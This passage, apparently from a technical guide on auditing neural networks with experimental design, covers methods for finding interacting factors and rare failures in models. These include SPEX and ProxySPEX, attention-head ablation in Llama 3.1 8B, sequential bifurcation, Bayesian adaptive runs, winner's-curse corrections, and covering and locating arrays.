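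Two other studies suggest that heads are sometimes the wrong unit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured how many heads carry the influence of one internal feature on another. In ordinary GPT-2, more than forty heads were needed to account for most of a typical connection, compared with five in a version retrained to use sparse attention. In a vision transformer, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that contributions to the output were hardly more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of the same hidden dimensions, though the contributions of individual dimensions were much sparser. Neither study measured accuracy under ablation, so they do not contradict the results on maths. But if forty heads matter instead of five, k · log(N/k) rises from 27 to 130, and a budget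 of 100 runs would probably be too small.

As with a fractional design, the auditor can test both assumptions by predicting the results of runs left out of the fit. Some of these runs should ablate a larger share of the heads, since interactions are more likely to appear then.

### Aliasing on purpose

If the test fails, the auditor may need to search for interactions. The Lasso can do this too, with one coefficient for every product of factors up to a chosen size. With products of up to three factors, this works for twenty factors, which need 1,351 coefficients, but a hundred factors need 166,751. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the products by letting many coefficients share a column and then working out which one is responsible for the effect.

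Suppose the response to four factors is

response = 3·x1 − 2·x2·x3

and the auditor does not know this. A full experiment would take 16 runs. The auditor instead uses two switches, a and b, each +1 or −1, and sets every factor by a rule, just as generators do in a fractional factorial design. This takes four runs, and the 16 possible coefficients collapse into four columns: the constant, a, b and ab.

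A poor choice of rules is x1 = ab, x2 = a, x3 = b and x4 = a. The product x2·x3 also equals ab, so the response is 3ab − 2ab = ab. The auditor sees a single coefficient of 1, which matches neither of the model's actual coefficients, 3 and −2.

A better choice is x1 = a, x2 = b, x3 = a and x4 = ab.

| a | b | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | 1 |
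| + | − | + | − | + | − | 5 |
| − | + | − | + | − | − | −1 |
| − | − | − | − | − | + | −5 |

Column a now gives (1 + 5 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3, and column ab gives (1 − 5 + 1 − 5)/4 = −2. The two coefficients are in separate columns, but the auditor cannot yet tell which effects produced them. The −2 could come from x4, x1·x2, x2·x3 or x1·x3·x4, which are all equal in these four runs.

To find out, the auditor repeats the four runs with one factor reversed in each. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose product contains that factor and leaves the others unchanged.

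| Factor reversed | Column a, good rules | Column ab, good rules | Column ab, poor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The coefficient of 3 changes sign only with factor 1, so it belongs to x1. The coefficient of −2 changes sign with factors 2 and 3, so it belongs to x2·x3. The auditor can recognise the merged coefficient in the last column because its size switches between 1 and 5, whereas a lone coefficient changes only in sign.

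SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, draws three sets of rules at random, so coefficients that merge in one set are often separate in another. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the columns of the other sets. Here, subtracting the 3 from the merged value of 1 would leave −2, which the auditor could then identify.

### When the saving begins

The example saves nothing. Four runs and four reversed copies make 20 runs, and there are only 16 configurations. The method pays off with many factors, because it reverses carefully chosen groups of factors instead of one at a time. The groups come from an error-correcting code, which engineers designed to recover messages from noisy signals. The pattern of sign changes plays the part of the message, and decoding it names the factors in the product. The total is

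runs ≈ C · 2^b · t · log2(n)

where n is the number of factors, C the number of rule sets, b the number of switches in each set, and t roughly the largest number of factors in a product that the code can identify. Kang and colleagues mostly used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. The exact numbers of runs for these settings are:

| Factors | SPEX runs | All configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,128 | 2,048 |
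| 15 | 21,504 | 32,768 |
| 100 | 31,488 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 43,008 | about 10³⁰¹ |

With 11 factors, the plan has almost eight times as many runs as there are configurations. It first needs fewer runs than the full experiment at 15 factors. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put the number of runs at about 20,000 for 100 factors, and it rises by only about a third from 100 factors to 1,000. When there are few factors, Kang and colleagues themselves suggest applying the Lasso directly to all products up to a chosen size.

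The number of columns limits how many large coefficients the method can handle. Eight switches give 256 columns per rule set, so if thousands of coefficients are large, nearly every column merges several of them and decoding fails. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

SPEX was tested by masking parts of a prompt. For a film review, each word is a factor that is either present or replaced by a blank token, and the response is the model's score for positive sentiment. The recovered coefficients were then used to predict the response to 10,000 new random maskings. The table gives the share of variation in those responses that the predictions explained.

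| Words in the review | Best fit with main effects only | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | too many to compute | 0.87 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too many to compute | 0.71 |

Interactions matter here, and pairs account for most of the gain where the researchers could compute them. The advantage was smaller on some question-answering tasks, for example 0.63 against 0.53 on questions about passages of 64 to 127 sentences. On long reviews, SPEX kept about 80 to 120 coefficients and left 13 to 29 percent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could come from many small effects or a few large, rare ones.

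A variant of the trolley problem shows what an interaction can add to an explanation. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8 percent of the time. A method that scores single words attributed the errors to the word "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms removed nearly all the errors. An auditor should test any recovered interaction in the same way, using edits that were not part of the search.

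### Using small interactions to find larger ones

Tens of thousands of runs is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes effect heredity, meaning that if x1·x2·x3 has a large coefficient, x1·x2 and x1 probably do too. Butler, Agarwal and their co-authors call this assumption "hierarchy".

To test this assumption, they took the largest coefficients for 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each coefficient, they removed one factor at a time from its product and recorded how often the smaller product was also on the list. The average was above 80 percent, but this measure is generous because the constant and the single factors score 1 almost automatically. If the four largest coefficients are the constant, x1, x2 and x1·x3, the average is 7/8, although the only interaction scores 1/2. A stricter measure, which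 requires every subset to be on the list, also supported the assumption, but its value fell as the list grew.

ProxySPEX then works as follows:

1. Mask a random half of the factors, on average, in each run and record the responses.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the results. Each tree splits the runs by whether one factor is on or off, then splits each part again by another factor, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left.
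3. Convert the trees into coefficients. A tree with one split, predicting 4 when a factor is at +1 and 2 when it is at −1, equals 3 + x. Deeper trees also contain products of the factors along each branch.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, usually about 200, and refit them if that improves predictions on runs held back from the fit.

Trees suit this assumption because they grow one split at a time. If the outcome depends on x1·x2 and x1 also has an effect of its own, a tree will probably split on x1 first, and the interaction can then be detected within each half. The earlier example, 3·x1 − 2·x2·x3, violates the assumption because splitting on x2 or x3 alone does not improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues report that trees did badly in simulations with ten interactions of five factors each and no lower-order effects.

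Whether ProxySPEX can find a fault therefore depends on the fault's pattern. A pair of backup components has equal coefficients for A, B and their product, so it satisfies ProxySPEX's assumption. The shortcut in Sarkar's image experiment violates it, because only the match between shape and position matters. When auditors suspect shortcuts, SPEX or a direct Lasso over pairs is safer, though both may need more runs.

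The tenfold reduction is also only in the number of model runs. Total time, which includes fitting the trees, fell by a factor of about 3 on the sentiment task and 5 on image captioning.

### Half the heads in three layers

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history as the response. They studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group they ran the model 5,000 times, each time with a random subset of about half the heads turned off. At 1.7 seconds a run, each group took around two and a half hours on one processor.

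Restricting the search to a few layers partly resolves the conflict over how many heads to ablate. Ablating half of a group of 96 heads removes under 5 percent of the model, so most of the network stays intact, yet each pair in the group is off together in about a quarter of the runs. The search would easily detect a backup pair within the group but would miss one split between two groups.

The researchers used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model. On 111 new questions, ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy at every pruning level tested than those of a Lasso with main effects only or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Pruning sometimes improved accuracy over the full model. With so few questions, an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so the consistent order of the methods is better evidence than the gap at any one pruning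 level.

Heads in the first three layers acted almost additively, but interactions were much stronger in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. The experimental procedure may contribute to these interactions. After ablating heads, the researchers scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, doubling them if half were gone. The effect of one head then depends on how many others in its layer are on, which creates interactions even if the heads do not otherwise affect one another. The scaling cannot easily explain the trend with depth, since it applied to the early layers too, but repeating some runs without it would show how much of the pattern remains.

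### A direct comparison on maths

Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B. They ablated five heads from each method and measured the fall in accuracy.

| Method | Runs | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Balanced Lasso | 300 | 1,024 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Balanced Lasso | 100 | 1,024 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The Lasso did as well with fewer runs and a search ten times as wide. The comparison is not quite fair to either method. ProxySPEX had only 500 runs, a tenth of the number used in its own attention-head study, but it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads known to matter most. The 0.8-point gap between the methods also means little, because results vary between experiments. In a separate test in the same paper, the Lasso with 300 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by 52.4 points on average.

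More importantly, the test measures how well a method finds heads that do damage when ablated, which depends mostly on main effects. It supports using the simple Lasso to find a few critical heads. It does not measure whether the Lasso can find backup heads or predict the effects of ablating other combinations of heads, and those are the reasons to estimate interactions.

### From masked words to changed concepts

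Most of the evidence for SPEX and ProxySPEX comes from masking words, sentences or image patches, which differs from intervening on a concept. Masking "never" in "her acting never fails to impress" turns a positive review into a negative one. The change in the model's score shows that it uses the word, but not whether it represents the quality of the acting. To test that, the auditor would rewrite the praise of the acting as criticism and leave the rest of the review unchanged.

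Masking words also requires a separate search for each prompt, because the third word of one review doesn't correspond to the third word of another. A concept factor, such as food sentiment or an attention head, keeps its meaning across prompts. The auditor can therefore average the response over a fixed evaluation set, as both attention-head studies did, and run one search for all the prompts. However, averaging can hide an interaction that appears in only a few of them.

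The same mathematics applies when the factors are concepts, because it requires only that each factor have two levels. The assumption that effects are sparse and hierarchical needs to be checked again. That pattern was found in reviews with half their words missing, which are unlike anything people write, and it may not hold for fluent text with several concepts changed. The auditor has to test it on held-out configurations of the actual factors.

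SPEX needs every run in each block of 256 to calculate its columns, so one impossible configuration makes the whole block unusable. The Lasso and boosted trees can use whatever runs are available, though losing many of them can leave factors correlated. Random subsets are usually more practical for concept edits because some combinations of edits contradict each other.

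## Choosing later runs from earlier results

An auditor who uses the Lasso or SPEX chooses every run before seeing any response. Because networks return outputs quickly, the auditor can instead use each result to choose the next run. This can save many runs when few factors matter, but one misleading early result can lead the auditor to test the wrong factors in all the later runs.

### Halving a group of heads

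Suppose exactly one of 64 attention heads matters for a task, and there is no noise. The auditor first ablates heads 1 to 32. If the score falls, the important head is among them, and if not, it is among the other 32. Each later test ablates half of the remaining candidates, so six tests find the head. Testing the heads individually could take 63 tests.

Sequential bifurcation extends this idea to several important factors. The auditor measures the response with every factor at its low level and with every factor at its high level, then splits the factors into two groups. If effects add up, one new run gives the effect of both groups, because the second is the total minus the first. The auditor keeps splitting any group with a noticeable effect and drops the rest. For 64 heads without noise, the number of runs depends on how many heads matter and where they are in the list:

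| Important heads | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 8, all in one block of eight | 12 |
| 8, one in each block of eight | 33 |
| 64 | 65 |

Changing one head at a time always takes 65 runs, so choosing later runs from earlier results saves the most runs when few heads matter and the auditor has listed similar heads next to each other.

Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, used the method on a simulated supply chain with 92 factors and found the 11 most important in 21 steps. They assumed they knew the sign of every main effect, so they could define each factor's high level as the one that raises costs. A group's total effect is then an upper limit on the effect of each member. When they stopped, the upper limit for any of the other factors was 12,792, while the smallest effect among the 11 was 241,809.

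If noise hides an effect at the first split, the method can wrongly discard half the heads. Woods and Lewis mention versions of the method that control the rates of false alarms and missed effects.

### How halving can miss important heads

Effects of opposite sign can cancel when heads are ablated together. Suppose ablating head 5 lowers the logit difference by 1 and ablating head 20 raises it by 1. Ablating heads 1 to 32 together then changes nothing, so an auditor who is repeatedly halving a set of 64 heads to find a single one moves on to heads 33 to 64. Every later test also shows no change, and the auditor arrives at head 64 by elimination, without ever having ablated it. Testing head 64 alone would expose the mistake but would not find heads 5 and 20.

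Language models contain such opposing heads, including the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Kleijnen and colleagues advise testing any factor of unknown sign individually. If there are too many heads to test this way, the auditor can shuffle them and repeat the search, since any two heads have about a 51 percent chance of landing in different halves. Measuring the change across the whole vocabulary also helps, because two heads that cancel on one pair of words are unlikely to cancel on every word.

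Ablating half the heads at a time can also miss redundant heads. Suppose the model needs at least one of heads 5 and 40. Ablating heads 1 to 32 leaves head 40, and ablating heads 33 to 64 leaves head 5, so neither ablation appears to do harm. The damage shows up only when both halves are ablated together.

Kleijnen and colleagues' version keeps the first group at its high level while testing the second. Here it would find head 40, because head 5 is already ablated, but would wrongly classify head 5 as unimportant. Adding the mirror image of each run, as in a foldover, finds both heads. The effects of heads 5 and 20 still cancel, though. Some of the mirror runs also ablate nearly every head, which may leave too little of the model working to measure anything.

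A simpler safeguard is to retest removals together before accepting them. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) did this while searching simulated neural circuits for small sets of neurons that could still perform a task. On artificial test systems, removals that had each been harmless alone failed together in 73 percent of checks when the system contained a redundant pair, and never when effects were additive.

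They also tested the search on a simulation of fly walking in which a published circuit uses only three of 4,459 searchable neurons. Five of seven searches got down to three neurons in 66 to 97 evaluations, and three of those five found the published circuit. The other two searches stopped with 174 and 3,901 neurons, although they had plenty of budget left. An auditor should therefore repeat an adaptive search from several random starting points and report all the outcomes.

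The greedy search from the previous section is also adaptive. The version in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) stops after ten heads, or when a step adds less than 5 percent of the first step's effect. Greedy search can find a backup head after removing the main one, as conditional co-ablation is designed to do, but it may stop before choosing either of two heads that compensate equally for each other's removal.

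### Switching factors on at random

Group splitting works best when effects are additive. Shyamal and colleagues propose a design that can also estimate interactions. It is based on laboratory experiments in which each cell receives a random mixture of treatments. The auditor gives each factor a probability of being on, called its dosage, and uses these probabilities to draw every configuration at random.

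They prove that a dosage of one half for every factor is nearly optimal in a single round. With n runs, its expected squared error is within a factor of 1 + O(ln(n)/n) of the lowest that any dosages can achieve. This holds however many factors can interact at once, provided the regression includes all interactions up to that size.

The reason is that a dosage of one half makes the columns of the regression uncorrelated on average. For two products of factors, the average product of their columns is

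Π (2·dᵢ − 1)

taken over the factors i that appear in only one of the two products, where dᵢ is the dosage of factor i. At one half, every such average is zero. If all dosages are 0.9, the columns for x1 and x1·x2 have an average product of 0.8, so the regression has trouble separating their effects.

The proof assumes that interactions among more than k factors are exactly zero, for a chosen k, that the coefficients have a bounded total size, and that the noise is independent and equally large in every configuration. Ablating half of a model's heads often breaks the model and can violate the last assumption. Shyamal and colleagues also consider a limit on the average number of factors switched on. Under that limit, giving every factor the same lower dosage is nearly optimal for additive responses, and simulations with pairwise interactions were consistent with this.

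The theorem about dosage is more useful than the bound on the number of runs. For p factors, the paper proves that O(k·p^(3k)·ln p) runs are enough for an accurate estimate. With 20 factors and pairwise interactions (k = 2), p^(3k) alone is 64 million, about 61 times the number of possible configurations. In simulations with 20 factors, a dosage of one half was already best with 1,000 runs.

A carefully chosen fraction can still do slightly better than random configurations. With eight factors, no interactions and 64 runs, the average squared error was 0.14 for a resolution V fraction and 0.16 for random configurations at half dosage.

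### What later rounds add

After the first round, Shyamal and colleagues choose new dosages by minimising an acquisition function, a formula that rates possible next experiments. It is

Σ 1/λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that combines the configurations already run with those expected from the new dosages. A small eigenvalue means that the runs so far say little about some combination of coefficients. The new dosages therefore fill gaps that chance left in the earlier rounds.

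This formula uses the earlier configurations but not the earlier responses. A terrible score at one configuration would not make the next round any more likely to include configurations near it.

The benefit in simulations was correspondingly modest. Over ten rounds of 75 runs with 15 factors and pairwise interactions, the optimised dosages did about as well as a dosage of one half in every round. They did clearly better with five factors, 16 runs per round and much more noise. They also beat a resolution V fraction in the early rounds, but the fraction did as well in later rounds. An auditor with five factors would normally run all 32 configurations, so these results are a weak reason to prefer optimised dosages in an audit.

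### Choosing the most informative run

Bayesian experimental design can use earlier responses as well. The auditor lists possible explanations, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every run. The auditor then chooses the run with the largest expected information gain, the average amount by which its result would reduce uncertainty about the explanations.

Suppose an auditor considers two explanations equally likely: heads A and B back each other up, or the model has no backups. The auditor doesn't know that the real backups are A and C. A working model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.9, and a model that has lost both backups answers correctly with probability 0.1. The table gives the probability of a correct answer in each case.

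| Heads ablated | If A and B are backups | If there are no backups | Expected information gain | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gain is the uncertainty about the answer before the run minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the auditor knew the right explanation. For A and B, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Ablating A alone gains nothing because both explanations predict the same answer.

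The auditor therefore ablates A and B. After three correct answers, the probability of "no backups" is 99.9 percent, although it is false. Ablating A and C would reveal the error, but its expected gain is zero, so the auditor never tries it and grows more confident in the wrong answer with more runs.

The auditor can fix this example by giving even a 1 percent prior probability to A and C being the backups. After two correct answers with A and B ablated, that explanation is more likely than A and B being the backups, so the auditor ablates A and C in the next run. But an auditor can only assign a prior probability to failures that someone has thought of.

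In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in regression. When the assumed equation was wrong, adaptively chosen data could give worse predictions than representative data, and the bias grew with the equation's error. Assuming more noise reduced the bias. They also note that in ordinary linear regression with known noise, the most informative next run doesn't depend on the earlier responses, as with Shyamal and colleagues' formula. To follow up a suspicious result, the auditor needs several rival models to compare.

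*Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs* (Consonni and Deldossi, 2014) presents a method for choosing follow-up runs where the likely models' predictions differ most. The method was tested on a chemical reactor experiment with five factors, starting from eight of the 32 configurations. After those eight runs, no factor had more than a 47 percent probability of having an effect. After four more, a model with factors B, D and E had an 86 percent probability. The method started with every possible set of active factors, so it was less likely to exclude the right explanation than the auditor with two hypotheses.

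Other methods try to limit the damage from a wrong model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) includes a separate score for experiments likely to reveal that the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) optimises for the worst case within a chosen limit on model error. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports results similar to the standard method's when the model is right and usually better when it is wrong. An auditor can use these methods but should also choose some runs without using the model.

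### A practical order for the runs

For an audit with 20 two-level factors and a budget of about 200 configurations, a reasonable plan is:

1. **Screen.** Run a 64-run resolution IV fraction, which separates main effects from pairwise interactions.
2. **Resolve ambiguous effects.** Spend about 16 runs on configurations where the remaining explanations predict different responses.
3. **Search near suspicious results.** Take the three worst configurations and change each of the 20 factors in turn, which takes 60 runs. This shows which factors each failure depends on.
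4. **Check what the screen cleared.** Draw 60 configurations at random, varying all the factors, including those that seemed not to matter.
5. **Confirm.** Repeat the most important findings on prompts that played no part in the search.

The split is a judgement, but the auditor should fix the fourth step's share in advance, because following up suspicious results can easily use up the whole budget. If 5 percent of configurations fail, a random sample of 60 will include at least one failure 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent fail, the chance is 45 percent.

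To check the factors they had ruled out, Kleijnen and colleagues set them all low and then all high, and found no significant difference. For a network, random settings are a better check, because effects of opposite sign would also cancel when comparing all low with all high.

Searching near failures also distorts the observed failure rate. Suppose a suspicious region contains 10 percent of configurations, half of them fail, and none fail elsewhere, so the true rate is 5 percent. If the auditor draws 70 percent of runs from all configurations and 30 percent from the region, 18.5 percent of runs will fail.

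*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects this by weighting each run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used. In this example, runs inside the region get a weight of 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 and those outside get 0.9/0.63 = 1.43, which brings the expected failure rate back to 5 percent. The correction works even if the suspicious region changes during the search, as long as the auditor sets the sampling probabilities for each run before seeing its result. Drawing a fixed share of runs from all configurations also keeps any weight from becoming very large.

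Asiaee's own experiments compared compressed versions of a small digit-recognition network with the original. Directing runs towards failures did not clearly reduce the number of runs needed. The table gives the median number of tests over five repetitions.

| Claim to establish | Random sampling | Sampling that learns from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is below 70% | 88 | 118 |
| Agreement is above 90% | 1,217 | 3,800 |

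For the first claim, the adaptive method was faster than random sampling in three of the five repetitions, so the two performed roughly equally. About 45 percent of tests of that claim found disagreements, and random sampling found them easily. Adaptive sampling may help more when failures are rare and similar to one another, but this experiment did not test that.

### Why the largest estimate is too large

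The last step of the plan needs new prompts because the search tends to select results that are too high by chance. Suppose two heads both have a true effect of 1, and each measurement is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. Each measurement is unbiased, but the larger one averages 1.25 because it is 1.5 in three of the four possible cases and 0.5 in the other.

As with the IRS for image models, the bias grows with the number of candidates. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to the top. When one candidate is far ahead, luck hardly affects which one wins, so little correction is needed.

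Mahdavi and colleagues' fly simulation shows how selection could change a verdict. Two of their searches found an alternative set of three neurons that seemed to lower performance by 0.041, within the limit of 0.05. On 32 new draws of the simulation's parameters, the alternative lowered performance by 0.078 and failed, while the published circuit passed. The new test also used finer numerical settings, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

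In *Valuing Winners* (2026), Berman, Zhang and Zhao compared several statistical corrections and found none that was best in every setting. Cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, reduced bias best when the candidates were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. Auditors can usually avoid having to choose a correction, because new prompts are easy to obtain. They can use all the search data to choose a configuration and then estimate its effect from the new prompts alone.

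Remeasuring the chosen configuration on new prompts corrects its estimated score drop, but can't establish that it is the worst configuration. Suppose the search estimates a drop of 3.2 for a configuration whose true drop is 2.6, while another configuration has a true drop of 3.0. Remeasuring the chosen configuration will give about 2.6, which is 0.4 below the true worst case. The auditor should therefore report 2.6 as the drop in the worst configuration found, and remeasure the close runners-up on the same new prompts.

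## Finding failures that need a rare combination

A failure can occur only when several factors are each at a particular level. Changing any one of them removes the failure, so searches may never come near the worst configuration. To find such failures, an auditor chooses runs that include as many combinations as possible, even if this makes estimates of average effects less precise.

### How averaging dilutes a rare failure

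For a factor x coded −1 or +1, the expression (1 + x)/2 equals 1 at +1 and 0 at −1. Suppose a model's score drops by 1 only when five factors are all at +1. The size of the drop is then

(1 + x1)/2 · (1 + x2)/2 · (1 + x3)/2 · (1 + x4)/2 · (1 + x5)/2

Multiplying this out gives 1/32 times the sum of 32 products, from the constant up to x1·x2·x3·x4·x5. The failure therefore changes each of the five main-effect coefficients by only 1/32. If the failure requires some factors at −1 instead, only the signs of the coefficients change. All 31 coefficients besides the constant have the same size, so the main effects account for 5/31, or 16 percent, of the variation the failure causes. Including all ten two-factor interactions raises this to 48 percent.

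Noise makes averages even less useful. If each run has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a failing run scores four standard deviations too low, but a coefficient of 1/32 reaches three standard errors only after 576 runs. In the twelve-run Plackett-Burman audit of the mug model, the triple fault likewise lowered one score sharply but did not show up in the estimates for its three factors.

The auditor should therefore read individual runs as well as averages, and make enough of them to hit the combination. A random configuration sets t factors to the required levels with probability 2^−t, however many other factors the audit has. The number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit is

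N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 2^−t)

rounded up, or about 3 · 2^t.

| Factors the failure needs | Each coefficient, for a drop of 1 | Random runs for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 23 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 95 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

These figures are for one particular combination. With twenty factors, there are 9,120 ways to choose three factors and a level for each, and 23 random runs will miss about 420 of them.

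### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a set of runs that includes every combination of levels of any t factors at least once. The table below varies four factors in pictures that all contain a mug. Its first five runs are a covering array of strength 2. In any two columns, those runs include − −, − +, + − and + +. (The last three runs and the results are for the next step.)

| Run | Light (+ bright) | Setting (+ street) | Person (+ in view) | Camera (+ overhead) | Result |
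|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | pass |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | fail |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | pass |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | pass |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | pass |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | pass |
| 7 | − | − | + | − | pass |
| 8 | − | + | − | − | fail |

The five-run array follows a recipe that *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes for any number of two-level factors. The first of the n runs sets every factor to −1. Each factor is then set to +1 in n/2 of the remaining runs, rounded up, and no two factors share the same pattern. Six runs are enough to cover every pair among 10 factors, seven among 15, and fourteen among 1,024, because for a fixed strength the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

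Increasing the strength, which is the size of the combinations covered, adds many more runs than adding factors does. For ten factors, Lawrence and colleagues give a minimum of 12 runs for combinations of three and 24 for combinations of four. The exact minimum is unknown for combinations of five (between 48 and 56) and six (between 96 and 116). All of these are well below the 1,024 runs of a full experiment, and below the number of random runs needed for a 95 percent chance of hitting just one chosen combination of the same size. Tools such as ACTS, PICT and CASA, all listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), build larger arrays.

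Some designs from earlier sections are also covering arrays. The twelve-run Plackett-Burman design has the fewest runs possible for a covering array of strength 3 with eleven factors. A regular fraction of resolution R covers every combination of levels for any R − 1 factors, so the 64-run screen for twenty factors covers all triples. But it may omit half the level combinations for some groups of four factors.

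A covering array can test every pair of 1,024 attention heads in fourteen runs, but each run turns off about half the heads, which would probably break the model. Ablating only twenty heads per run, about 2 percent, tests the joint removal of 190 of the 523,776 pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 2,757 runs. Covering arrays are therefore better suited to input edits, or to a small group of components, than to searching a whole network for backup heads.

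### Identifying the responsible combination

A covering array can reveal that a failure exists without identifying its cause. In the first five runs of the table, only run 2 fails. If one pair of levels is responsible, it could be dim light with a street, with a person or with an overhead camera, since each of these pairs occurs only in run 2.

Runs 6 to 8 separate the three. Dim light passes with an overhead camera in run 6 and with a person in run 7, but fails with a street in run 8. With all eight runs, every pair of levels occurs in a different set of runs, so the pattern of failures identifies any single faulty pair. This property makes the design a *locating array*. (Eight runs is not the minimum, since Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a locating array for four factors with seven.)

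The answer can be wrong if the model has more faults than the auditor assumed. Suppose runs 1, 6 and 7 fail. A single faulty pair, dim light in a kitchen, would explain this. But the results would be the same if a second pair, a kitchen with nobody in view, were also faulty, because that pair occurs only in runs 1 and 6.

A *detecting array* avoids this ambiguity for up to a chosen number of faults, d. Every harmless combination occurs in at least one run that contains no faulty ones. The auditor can therefore clear every combination that appears in a passing run, and those left are faulty. If there are more than d faults, some harmless combinations may not be cleared, but the auditor will not clear a faulty one. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) compares array sizes for an imaginary shopping app with 72 configurations. For pairs and a single fault, its covering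 array has 13 runs, its locating array 19 and its detecting array 24. The paper also extends detecting arrays to systems in which some combinations are impossible, such as same-day delivery abroad.

Locating several faults at once is hard, mainly because building the array takes so much computing. For twenty factors with three levels each, there are 1,710 possible faulty pairs and about 1.5 million ways to choose up to two of them. Checking that every two choices give different patterns takes over a trillion comparisons. An auditor who can choose later runs from earlier results may not need such an array. After run 2 failed, the auditor could also have identified the cause in four more runs by changing its four factors back one at a time.

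These guarantees assume that each run's result is reliable. Dougherty and colleagues find that a seven-run array for 15 factors covers 39.3 percent of the pairs of levels only once, so one misleading result could hide a failure caused by any of those pairs. When responses are noisy, they recommend arrays that cover each combination several times.

### How many factors real failures need

A covering array is useful only if its strength is at least the number of factors that must combine to cause the failure. The usual evidence that a low strength is enough comes from studies of ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings would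 have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70 percent of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that single settings triggered 67 percent of failures in the NASA system. Single settings and pairs together accounted for 93 percent, and adding triples brought the total to 98 percent. Most failures need only one or two factors, and progressively fewer need three or more, a general pattern the guide calls the interaction rule.

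These studies could count only failures that someone had noticed, and a failure that needs ten factors may never occur in testing or use. In the 2004 comparison, however, products already on the market failed in simpler ways than products still in development, which is some evidence against a large number of unnoticed complex failures. If there were many, the products on the market should have failed in more complex ways, because testing would have removed the simple faults.

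It is less clear that the rule holds for neural networks. In ordinary code, a failure often occurs only when a few nested conditions are met, such as low pressure and high volume. A network adds up many small contributions, so a failure might need any eight of ten mild disturbances. An array of strength 6 is not guaranteed to include a run with eight of them. However, 5.5 percent of random configurations would trigger this failure, and so would a single run with all ten disturbances. A failure that needs many factors can therefore be easier to find than that number suggests.

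### What tests of neural networks have found

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well covering arrays find failures in models that answer questions about pictures. They combined five ways of degrading the picture, such as blur, with five ways of corrupting the question, such as typing errors. Each had four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400 on four models, so they could check what any smaller test would have missed.

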